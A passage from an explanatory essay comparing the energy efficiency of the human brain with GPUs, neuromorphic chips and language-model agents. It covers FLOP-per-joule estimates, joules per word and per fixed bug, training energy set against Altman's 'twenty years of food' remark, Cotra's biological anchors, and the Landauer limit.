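The trend looks faster if the number format changes between chips. Going from the H100 at 16 bits to the Rubin at 4 bits gives a 14-fold gain in four years, or 93% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, for mixing 16-bit with 4-bit speeds, which gives nearly twice the rate they measured. Designers who have already gone from 16 bits to 4 can make only a few more such reductions.

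FLOP per joule can understate progress. NVIDIA projects that a Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor when both run the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. Faster memory accounts for much of the projected gain, and FLOP per joule based on peak speed does not reflect it.

### Why published gaps differ by ten orders of magnitude

Olin-Ammentorp found one of the smallest gaps in energy efficiency between chips and the brain by counting an operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 of these operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit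 integers approach or exceed that figure. Olin-Ammentorp expects that within a decade a digital multiplication may take no more energy than a synaptic operation.

By this measure the Rubin is already within the brain's range. It performs 9.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Applying one weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip applies 4.9 trillion weights per joule, compared with at least 3.5 trillion for the brain. The comparison assumes that a synapse only multiplies two numbers, which Olin-Ammentorp calls "undoubtedly reductive". If each synaptic event were equivalent to a hundred FLOP instead of one or two, the brain would be far more efficient than the chip.

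Sharma uses 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17 that Sharma describes as a rough yardstick. Liang uses 10^18 operations a second and 25 watts, or 4 × 10^16 operations per joule. Liang takes the 10^18 from earlier literature without deriving it. On Olin-Ammentorp's counts of synapses and spikes, it would require between 1,400 and 14,000 operations for every spike that arrives at a synapse. A great deal of computing inside each neuron could justify that many operations, but this would have to be argued for, and the size of Liang's gap depends almost entirely on the 10^18 figure.

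Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give a still higher estimate of the brain's computing power, up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres, which they say minimizes energy use, and found that slightly different starting conditions led to different repeating patterns of spikes. They ran one group of five neurons from 221,551 starting conditions. They treat each repeating pattern as stored information, estimate how many patterns a whole brain could hold, and convert the memory it could operate on each second into FLOP/s. They use the same approach to estimate that the brain can store up to 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, more than 10,000 times Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure.

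This is a weak basis for estimating computing power, since a pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders but does no arithmetic. Ma and Guo say that their model of the brain is not well suited to floating-point operations. They report that the brain is seven to eight orders of magnitude more efficient than silicon chips, but part of that gap comes from rating the chips at 64-bit precision, at which an H100 is 29 times slower than at 16-bit. The study has since appeared in the *National Science Review*, and *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on it, calls it "pioneering".

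Claims that an artificial brain would need billions of watts come from scaling up detailed simulations of biological brains. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan started with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied that by ten for a whole mouse brain, then by a thousand for a human one, which gave 2.7 gigawatts.

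The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, taking more than eight hours to reproduce one second. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied by this factor too, and concluded that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times as efficient as the computer. Their ratio is four times too high, because dividing 2.7 gigawatts by their 12 watts for the brain gives 2.25 × 10^8, not the 9 × 10^8 they print, but a factor of four hardly matters here. They then required a superintelligence to outdo all eight billion human brains threefold, and calculated that it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's output.

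The paper's inputs imply that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, several hundred million times Carlsmith's figure. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation needs 1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s at its slow pace, and running it in real time would take 30,000 times more. The computer was also inefficient by present standards, at about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, though a biological simulation could not make full use of the H100's 16-bit speed.

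Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but they insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they allow a saving of perhaps a thousandfold for leaving out the biological detail. They do not show that this detail is computation in the relevant sense. Simulating the electrical behaviour of each of an H100's 80 billion transistors would also take vastly more computing than the chip itself provides, but that does not mean engineers cannot match the H100's efficiency. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the claim that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces, and names Blue Brain as the benchmark.

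The table compares each of the five accounts of the brain with the same H100 at 16-bit precision, using the power that account assumes for the brain.

| Source | Operations per second | What it assumes | Brain's lead over an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | One operation per spike at a synapse | 2.5 to 25 |
| Sharma | 10^16 | Middle of a published range | 350 |
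| Liang | 10^18 | Figure from earlier literature | 28,000 |
| Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10^18 | Possible firing patterns converted to FLOP/s | 220,000 |
| *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* | 4 × 10^23 | Detailed biological simulation in real time | 26 billion |

### Weight

If a 1.4-kilogram brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it provides about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per kilogram. A bare chip weighs little but cannot run without its power supply and cooling, so it makes sense to compare the brain with a whole rack. NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs delivers 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The specifications do not list its weight, but it would have to weigh about 400 kilograms to match the brain's performance per kilogram. That weight would be about 4 tonnes if the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and about 4 kilograms if it performs 10^17.

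Suppose that the rack weighs 1.5 tonnes and that its share of the pumps, pipes and chillers outside weighs another 1.5 tonnes. The table shows whether the hardware or the brain then provides more 16-bit FLOP/s per kilogram, and by what factor.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Rack alone, 1.5 tonnes | Rack with cooling plant, 3 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | rack, 27 | rack, 13 |
| 10^14 | rack, 2.7 | rack, 1.3 |
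| 10^15 | brain, 3.7 | brain, 7.4 |
| 10^16 | brain, 37 | brain, 74 |
| 10^17 | brain, 370 | brain, 740 |
| 10^18 | brain, 3,700 | brain, 7,400 |

With 8-bit numbers, the rack alone would provide slightly more FLOP/s per kilogram than a brain assumed to perform 10^15 FLOP/s. The machine does better by weight than by energy because its GPUs use about 86 watts per kilogram of the assumed rack, six times as much as a brain uses per kilogram. The cooling plant is needed to remove the resulting heat. Including the body's weight reverses the result for the 10^15 brain, because a 70-kilogram person provides less than a tenth as many FLOP/s per kilogram as the rack, or about a seventh if the rack's cooling is also included. These differences matter little for a machine that stays in a building, but they do matter for a robot that has to carry its own computer and battery.

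### Memory

The chip falls furthest behind the brain in memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the memory of the brain's synapses at 59 to 590 terabytes, which is 740 to 7,400 times the H100's 80 gigabytes. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory attached to its GPUs, so matching the synapses would take 3 to 28 racks. Their GPUs alone would draw 370 kilowatts to 3.7 megawatts.

Those racks would have far more arithmetic capacity than necessary, enough for 800 to 8,200 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A whole site has the same imbalance. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt installation has the arithmetic capacity of 160,000 such brains, but its 12,000 terabytes of GPU memory would hold the synaptic contents of only 20 to 200.

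The rack also has cheaper memory attached to its ordinary processors. Including it brings the total to 75 terabytes, just above the low estimate for one brain, but the GPUs read this memory much more slowly than their own.

The gap is closing slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as their 16-bit speed does. At that pace, a single GPU would reach 59 terabytes of memory in the early 2050s and 590 terabytes in the 2060s.

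A machine may not need that much memory. One of NVIDIA's projections assumes training a model with 10 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, these would take up 5 terabytes, a twelfth of the low estimate for the brain. Either useful work needs much less memory than the brain has, or chips have to make up for their small memories by sharing one model among many users.

### Chips modelled on neurons

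Neuromorphic chips imitate two features of the brain that save energy. They keep the weights next to the circuits that use them, and many compute only when a spike arrives. At 0.7 spikes a second, a synapse in the brain is idle nearly all the time. A GPU normally performs every multiplication in a block of numbers, including those by zero.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) say in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that the energy for moving data grows roughly with the cube of a system's size in a conventional design, but with the square if small blocks of memory are spread across the chip, which shortens the distances data travels. Some designs go further and do arithmetic in the memory itself. IBM's HERMES stores each weight in a cell whose electrical conductance can be adjusted. A voltage applied to the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance,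 which performs a multiplication, and currents that meet on one wire add up by themselves. This approach continues work by the engineer Carver Mead, who proposed using the physics of analogue circuits directly instead of building every operation from digital logic.

Katti and colleagues compare several such chips with the H100:

| Chip | Power (watts) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 2.26 | 15 trillion |
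| SpiNNaker2 | 0.72 | 6.4 trillion |
| IBM HERMES | 6.49 | 2.5 trillion at high precision, 9.8 trillion at low |
| IBM TrueNorth | 0.065 | 0.4 trillion synaptic operations |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 5.6 | 0.009 trillion |
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 5.65 trillion |

These figures are general efficiency ratings, not measurements of the energy used to complete a task, and the chips do not all count the same kind of operation. The H100's figure is for 8-bit operations with sparsity; without sparsity, it is 2.8 trillion. The Rubin performs 9.7 trillion dense 8-bit operations per joule, which now exceeds SpiNNaker2's figure and roughly equals that of HERMES at low precision. At 4 bits it performs 19 trillion, which also exceeds Loihi 2's figure. Newer manufacturing explains some of this, since SpiNNaker2 and TrueNorth use much older processes than the H100. TrueNorth is the easiest to compare with a brain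 because its makers count synaptic operations. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, the brain performs 9 to 90 times as many per joule.

Engineers have used these chips for small tasks. Katti and colleagues describe a Loihi system that steers an insect-sized drone using input from its camera, and a SpiNNaker system that finds routes through vegetation with a method based on how ants navigate. Riaz reports in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that event cameras, whose pixels respond only when the scene changes, already track objects and debris in space, and that the Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that have very little power available.

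None of these neuromorphic chips yet competes with a GPU at running a language model. Katti and colleagues report that networks of spiking neurons are hard to train and program, and that most neuromorphic chips run models first trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware. They think data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside NVIDIA's in the near term, because too few are available and they cannot batch requests well. They also acknowledge that no neuromorphic design has matched the brain's power consumption per neuron. Riaz expects the chips to work alongside GPUs, in jobs where saving power is decisive.

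## A language model and a person doing the same work

Comparisons per FLOP depend on the brain estimate, and nobody knows whether that should be 10^14 or 10^17. Comparing finished work avoids this problem, because we can calculate the energy behind a person's or a machine's answer without knowing how neurons compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made such a comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when asked about ChatGPT's electricity use. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy, including "20 years of life, and all of the food you eat". Altman thought it fair to compare a person answering a question with a trained model answering it, and said that by this measure AI had "probably" caught up already.

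### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp made the same comparison in numbers. People converse at a median rate of about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word at that rate. Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 language models on H100 and B200 chips from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025). The benchmark measures energy directly, whereas estimates based on a chip's rated power can be up to 4.1 times too high. Assuming two tokens per word, Olin-Ammentorp found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people. If anything, this assumption favours people, since Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, assumes only about 1.3 tokens per word.

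*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the benchmark's team, reports measurements of Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, running on a single B200. In ordinary conversation the model used 0.151 joules per token, or 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

### The same chip with fewer users

The result depends on the B200 handling up to 512 conversations at once. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for energy per token, (mb + k) / b, is equivalent to the m + k/b given earlier. Here k is the energy for loading the model, m is the energy each request adds, and b is the number of requests in the batch.

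Chung and colleagues also measured Qwen 3 32B with a batch of 128 and found that it used 0.209 joules per token. Fitting the formula to their two measurements gives k = 9.9 joules and m = 0.13 joules. The first three rows of the table are extrapolations from that fit.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word | Compared with 6 joules for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | brain better by 3.3 |
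| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 | about equal |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | model better by 4 |
| 128 | 0.21 | 0.42 | model better by 14 |
| 512 | 0.15 | 0.30 | model better by 20 |

Two measurements at large batch sizes are weak evidence for the first row, but a separate calculation gives a similar answer. Reading 32 billion 16-bit parameters takes 6 joules at the 11.68 picojoules per bit used earlier for the H100, and 13 joules at 26.1 picojoules per bit, another published figure for the same chip. So a model of this size would use two to four times as much energy per word as a brain when serving one person, and about the same amount when serving about four.

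A small enough model is efficient without batching. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of AI agents on consumer devices, cites measurements of a 2-billion-parameter model on an iPhone, which used about 3 milliamp-hours of battery charge to write 60 to 80 words. At a typical battery voltage, that is 0.5 to 0.7 joules per word. This is a tenth of the energy the brain uses per word, but few people would accept the model's writing in place of an expert's.

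### What belongs in the comparison

A word count doesn't measure quality, and it leaves out the thinking that both the model and the person do. Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never reads. Chung and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, answers to hard problems with reasoning switched on averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, compared with 717 tokens and 184 joules for conversation. The hard problems therefore used about 25 times as much energy, and length explains a factor of about ten. The rest arises because a model has to keep its intermediate results for everything written so far, and these fill the chip's memory, so fewer requests can share the chip. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 of the long problems.

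If the visible part of such an answer were 300 words long, the model would have used about 15 joules per word, more than twice the brain's 6. But people also think before they answer. The 4,625 joules would run a brain for just under four minutes, and many of the problems would take a person longer than that. The brain's figure of 6 joules per word is for chatting, and office work can take far more. Someone who spends four hours on a 1,000-word memo uses 288 joules of brain energy per word.

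Chung and colleagues measured only the GPUs, which they say account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Including the rest multiplies the energy per word by 1.4 to 2. Epoch AI estimates the GPUs' share at 40%, which would raise the multiplier to 2.5. Across these estimates, Qwen's 0.3 joules per word becomes 0.4 to 0.8 joules.

What is counted for the person makes a bigger difference. Counting the whole body raises the figure to 30 joules per word. Counting only the 1 watt (5%) that a demanding task adds to the brain's power use lowers it to 0.3 joules per spoken word, the same as Qwen uses in a full batch before overheads.

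Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 watts because the brain's upkeep is not optional. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, also emphasize that the brain's energy use varies little with what it is doing. They suggest that background processes at rest may save energy when the brain is active. That supports using 20 watts to judge the efficiency of the brain's design. But it is the wrong figure for deciding whether a company saves energy by giving a job to a machine, because the brain of the person who used to do the job still uses energy.

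In June 2025, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 61 seconds. He did not say how OpenAI had calculated this, but Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* found it reasonable in light of a similar estimate by Epoch AI, which was 0.3 watt-hours for an answer of about 500 tokens. At two tokens per word, Epoch AI's estimate comes to 4.3 joules per word, below the brain's 6. For short answers, then, "probably" seems right even on figures much less favourable to the machine than Qwen's.

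### Fixing a bug

An agent is a model that works in steps, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU energy agents used on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The agent receives the faulty code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests.

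Working alone, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B used an average of 57 kilojoules (16 watt-hours) per bug on a B200. It processed 2.7 million tokens but wrote only 15,400 of them. Nearly all the rest were text it had already read, because an agent's whole history goes back into the model at every step. The server keeps, or caches, its intermediate results for that text, so processing it again takes little energy. Cho and colleagues estimated 3.5 joules for each written token and 0.002 for each cached token, so the written tokens account for about nine-tenths of the energy. They amount to 7,700 words, so the run took 7.5 joules per word, slightly more than a person uses when talking.

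The energy used in failed attempts has to be included. Cho and colleagues report success rates for teams of agents, in which one model plays several roles. Such teams waste energy when one agent rereads and rewrites what another has already found, so the researchers added a "librarian" that remembers earlier searches. This cut the energy per bug by 11 to 30%. The table shows one team's energy divided by its success rate, with data-centre overhead added using the 50 to 70% share. The last column shows how long a brain could run on that energy. SWE-Bench-Live is a harder collection of more recent bugs.

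| Model and test | Energy per attempt | Success rate | Energy per bug fixed | With overhead | Brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 14.7 kJ | 71.6% | 20 kJ | 29–41 kJ | 24–34 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Verified | 71.8 kJ | 71.8% | 100 kJ | 143–200 kJ | 2.0–2.8 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Live | 82.6 kJ | 25% | 330 kJ | 472–661 kJ | 6.6–9.2 hours |

If an engineer needs an hour to fix a typical bug from the first collection, the smaller model uses about half as much energy as the engineer's brain, and the larger model uses two to three times as much as the brain. Both models use less than the engineer's whole body. The smaller model succeeds about as often as the larger one but uses much less energy because it activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

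These figures could be too high or too low. Cho and colleagues subtracted the power the GPU draws when idle, which makes the machine look more efficient. But 3.5 joules per written token is more than ten times what Chung and colleagues measured for a slightly larger model in big batches. It is about what one would expect from a chip serving a single agent, and a busy data centre should use much less. Dividing by the success rate also assumes that someone notices the failures. If an engineer spends half an hour checking each repair, their brain uses another 36 kilojoules, more than the smaller model used to produce a successful repair.

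### A day's work with larger models

The companies with the most capable models do not publish how much energy their agents use, so outsiders start from token counts, which the software records exactly, and estimate the energy per token. In January 2026, Couch, a programmer, estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used 41 watt-hours in the median session and 1,300 watt-hours on the median day. The calculation, which Couch called "napkin math", was based on an Epoch AI estimate for long queries to an older OpenAI model and on the assumption that energy was proportional to Anthropic's prices, so that a cached token took a tenth as much energy as a new one.

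The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own heavier use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). He typed 1,138 requests, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate of the energy used is 3 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 watt-hours per request.

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, followed one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks and 752 tasks. The work involved nearly a billion tokens, 95% of them cached. EcoLogits, an existing calculator that counts only the tokens a model writes, gave an energy estimate of 10 kilowatt-hours. The researchers' method, which also counts the energy used to read the cached text each time the model writes a token, gave about 250 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 105 to 585.

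| Estimate | Energy per day | Time a brain could run on it | Time a body could run on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, using EcoLogits | 0.19 kWh | 9.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Couch | 1.3 kWh | 65 hours | 13 hours |
| The Climate Brink | 3.0 kWh | 150 hours | 30 hours |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | 4.9 kWh | 245 hours | 49 hours |

The first and last rows describe the same work, so most of the uncertainty is about how much energy cached text uses. It accounts for about 90% of the energy in Vartziotis and colleagues' model, but less than a tenth in Cho and colleagues' measurements. Applying Cho's figures per token to the engineer's ten weeks gives 4.5 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy. However, the model Cho measured was probably much smaller than most of the ones the engineer used, and its contexts were shorter than the engineer's, whose calls drew on an average of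 250,000 cached tokens each. Batching does not reduce the energy used for cached text either, because each user has a different history. Even so, the measurements suggest that the true figure is well below 250, and Vartziotis and colleagues place their own estimate at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

The two estimates come to 13 and 330 watt-hours per task, enough to run a brain for 40 minutes and 16 hours respectively. Whether the machine uses less energy than the engineer's brain depends on how long the engineer would have taken alone, which is hard to find out. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, used a language model to estimate human working times from Claude Code transcripts, but had only 34 known times to check the estimates against. It warned that the method probably overstates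 the time savings, since people use agents where they expect them to help and are faster than average at their own speciality.

A rough calculation for a broader range of office work also gives similar energy use for the brain and an AI agent. Anand, writing on a personal blog, used tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which take people about seven hours on average. The brain uses 135 watt-hours in that time, while a frontier agent uses an estimated 50 to 500 to do the same task. The agent figure is a guess based on public estimates, but it overlaps with the other estimates in this section. It is therefore plausible that AI has caught up with the brain in energy efficiency on long tasks, but this could be wrong by a factor of ten.

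### Twenty years of food

At the whole body's 100 watts, 20 years of life come to:

100 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year = 17.5 megawatt-hours

The brain's share is 3.5 megawatt-hours. The total is a little high for a growing child, though it leaves out the energy needed to grow, transport and cook the food.

Clark (2025), in *How much energy does AI actually consume?*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took more than 50 gigawatt-hours, enough for 2,900 such upbringings. Epoch AI lists a later model, xAI's Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes for hardware in 2026, that run would take 139 gigawatt-hours, or 7,900 upbringings, and the older chips that trained it probably needed more. According to Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, the largest runs now draw over 100 megawatts, as much as a million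 people at rest.

Olin-Ammentorp calculated that the energy a person uses in 25 years, at 100 watts, is about enough to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. The size is only a guide, because the energy needed also depends on how much text the model is trained on. A model of this size is clearly less capable than a 25-year-old graduate.

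Altman is right that raising a person takes a lot of energy, but training a leading model takes thousands of times more.

### A lifetime of operations

The comparison can also be made in FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used it in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI. One of its benchmarks, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while growing up. As *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains, it multiplies Carlsmith's estimate by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

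10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training GPT-3, the leading language model when Cotra wrote, had taken about 10^23 operations, or a tenth of a lifetime. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24, or two and a half lifetimes, and Grok 4 took 500 lifetimes. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had taken less than 10^26 operations, or 100 lifetimes.

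Training Grok 4 took about 7,900 times as much energy as a twenty-year upbringing, mostly because it involved more computation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, and Grok 4's training took about 800 times as many. The remaining factor of ten comes from the chips, which perform a tenth as many FLOP per joule as a brain does when the whole body's energy is counted. This split depends on the brain estimate. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the training would have involved only 8 times as much computation as the upbringing, and the brain would perform 1,000 times as many FLOP per joule as the chips.

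Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight because she did not expect machines to learn as much as people do from a given amount of experience. She put most weight on estimates that scaled up the neural networks of the time. She estimated that a model as powerful as a brain would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters. The amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters and also depends on how long the model must wait to learn whether an action worked, which Cotra thought could be anything from a second to several years. A year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this range accounts for most of the gap between her lowest and highest medians, 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

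In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed this forecast, which had centred on the 2050s and by then seemed about twenty years too late. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would increase what developers could get from each FLOP by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was closer to 200%, which means it tripled each year. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of skill therefore falls quickly, and the factor of 800 applies to the largest run, not to a fixed level of skill.

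### Copies and ancestors

Copying a trained model spreads the energy used to train it over more work. If Grok 4 did the work of more than 7,900 people, its training would take less energy per worker than their upbringings did. But this comparison favors the model too much, because people work for about 40 years and a model may be obsolete after one. Spread over a career, an upbringing takes 0.44 megawatt-hours per year of work. A model used for only one year would have to do about 320,000 person-years of work to match that. With a billion users, this is less than 40 minutes of work for each of them.

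The final training run is also only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI compares companies' spending on final runs with their spending on all research computing, which includes experiments and models never released. If the total were five times the final run, each of the billion users would need to get a little over three hours of work from the model. Widely used models probably still pass this test, but many others would not.

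Altman also counted ancestors, and spoke of the "100 billion people that have ever lived" who learned to avoid predators and do science. At 17.5 megawatt-hours each, their upbringings took 1.75 million terawatt-hours, or 35 million times the energy used to train GPT-4. But language models learn from text those people wrote, on chips they invented, so this energy belongs on both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels out. It can also be shared out, as training energy can. Divided among 8 billion living people, it adds 12.5 upbringings per person. If it were counted only for people, the energy used to train GPT-4 would equal that of raising about 210 people instead of 2,900.

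Cotra's evolution anchor goes back further, covering all the computation by nervous systems in our ancestry. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP, or a few thousand FLOP/s per animal over roughly a billion years. Grok 4's training would have to be 2 × 10^14 times larger to match the total.

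Some readers treated that figure as an upper bound on the computation needed to create intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it counts the animals but not their surroundings. Evolution required no computation for weather, food and predators, but someone repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate them. In any case, the anchor was an estimate of how hard it might be to discover a mind from scratch, and neither a child nor a language model starts from scratch.

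### The replies to Altman

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports one criticism unrelated to energy. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want to see technology equated with human beings. He thought technology should "quietly recede into the background".

The objection also matters for energy accounting, because parents feed their children for reasons other than training them to answer queries, and will keep feeding them whatever machines can do. Counting food as part of the energy used for training makes sense when asking how efficiently brains learn, but it does not offset the electricity that AI adds to existing demand. Data centres of all kinds use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence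 use?* (2026), and new ones are concentrated in a few places. Altman accepted that the question about energy was fair and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power.

### Why brains learn on less

A person who heard 200 words a minute during every waking hour for their first 20 years would hear 1.4 billion words. Recent language models train on trillions. People learn from more than words, but the difference in data partly explains the difference in computation.

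Toyoizumi and colleagues look for explanations of the brain's efficiency in its architecture, signals and learning rules. Sparse signalling is the easiest of these to quantify. According to Olin-Ammentorp's figures, an average neuron receives about 4,200 spikes a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds, because inhibitory signals closely balance the excitatory ones.

People also start with a lot built in, though less than the figure of 10^41 might suggest. Whatever evolution contributes has to be passed on through the genome, whose 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes. This is 1/80,000 of even the low estimate for what the synapses store. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse, so it must mostly specify how to build a brain and how that brain should learn. Cotra used a version of this idea in another of her anchors, which gives a model only about as many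 parameters as the genome has bytes.

Brains and language models differ most in how they learn. Developers usually train a model by calculating how each parameter contributed to an error and adjusting all of them slightly, repeating this over the whole collection of text. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the brain learns on several timescales at once, from seconds for a new fact to months for a physical skill, and consolidates the results during sleep. It changes mainly the regions involved in a particular experience. Researchers have tried many alternatives to the standard training method, but Olin-Ammentorp reports that none yet lets a large language model efficiently select which of its parameters to update.

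## How far brains and chips are from physical limits

Once machines match the brain's efficiency, they will have little room left to improve if the brain is close to physical limits, but they could go on improving for decades if it uses a million times more energy than it has to. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be. Other forum members disputed his physics at length in 2023. The argument starts from the energy it takes to erase information.

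### The Landauer limit

Any device that stores a bit has two states, such as charged and uncharged. Erasing the bit means putting the device into one chosen state, whichever state it was in before. Two possibilities become one, which lowers the device's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat is:

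kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Carlsmith uses this limit to set an upper bound on his brain estimate, an approach he calls the limit method. If every FLOP needed to match the brain corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Ordinary arithmetic erases more than one bit per operation. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the forum member DaemonicSigil points out that adding two n-bit numbers and discarding them erases n bits, and allows up to 16 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication. At 8 to 16 erasures per operation, 20 watts is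 enough for 4 to 8 × 10^20 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

The step from erasures to FLOP is the doubtful one. Sharma warns that the two are not directly comparable. A computation can in principle avoid erasing anything, and a physical process that erases very little can still take an enormous number of FLOP to simulate. A sealed box of gas, for example, erases nothing, but tracking its molecules on a computer would take a great many FLOP. The bound holds only if the brain's useful work consists of steps that lose information much as digital arithmetic does. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive. He found some related arguments persuasive, including some that do not depend directly on Landauer's principle, and his reasoning from synapses and spikes gave much lower figures anyway.

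The bound is evidence against the 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s implied by Stiefel and Coggan's biological simulation, but it is too loose to help choose between 10^15 and 10^17. It also gives a first estimate of the brain's efficiency. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 400,000 times the minimum for an 8-bit multiplication. At 10^17, it uses 4,000 times the minimum. In 2021, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude, but Cannell thought this estimate was badly wrong.

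### Cannell's argument

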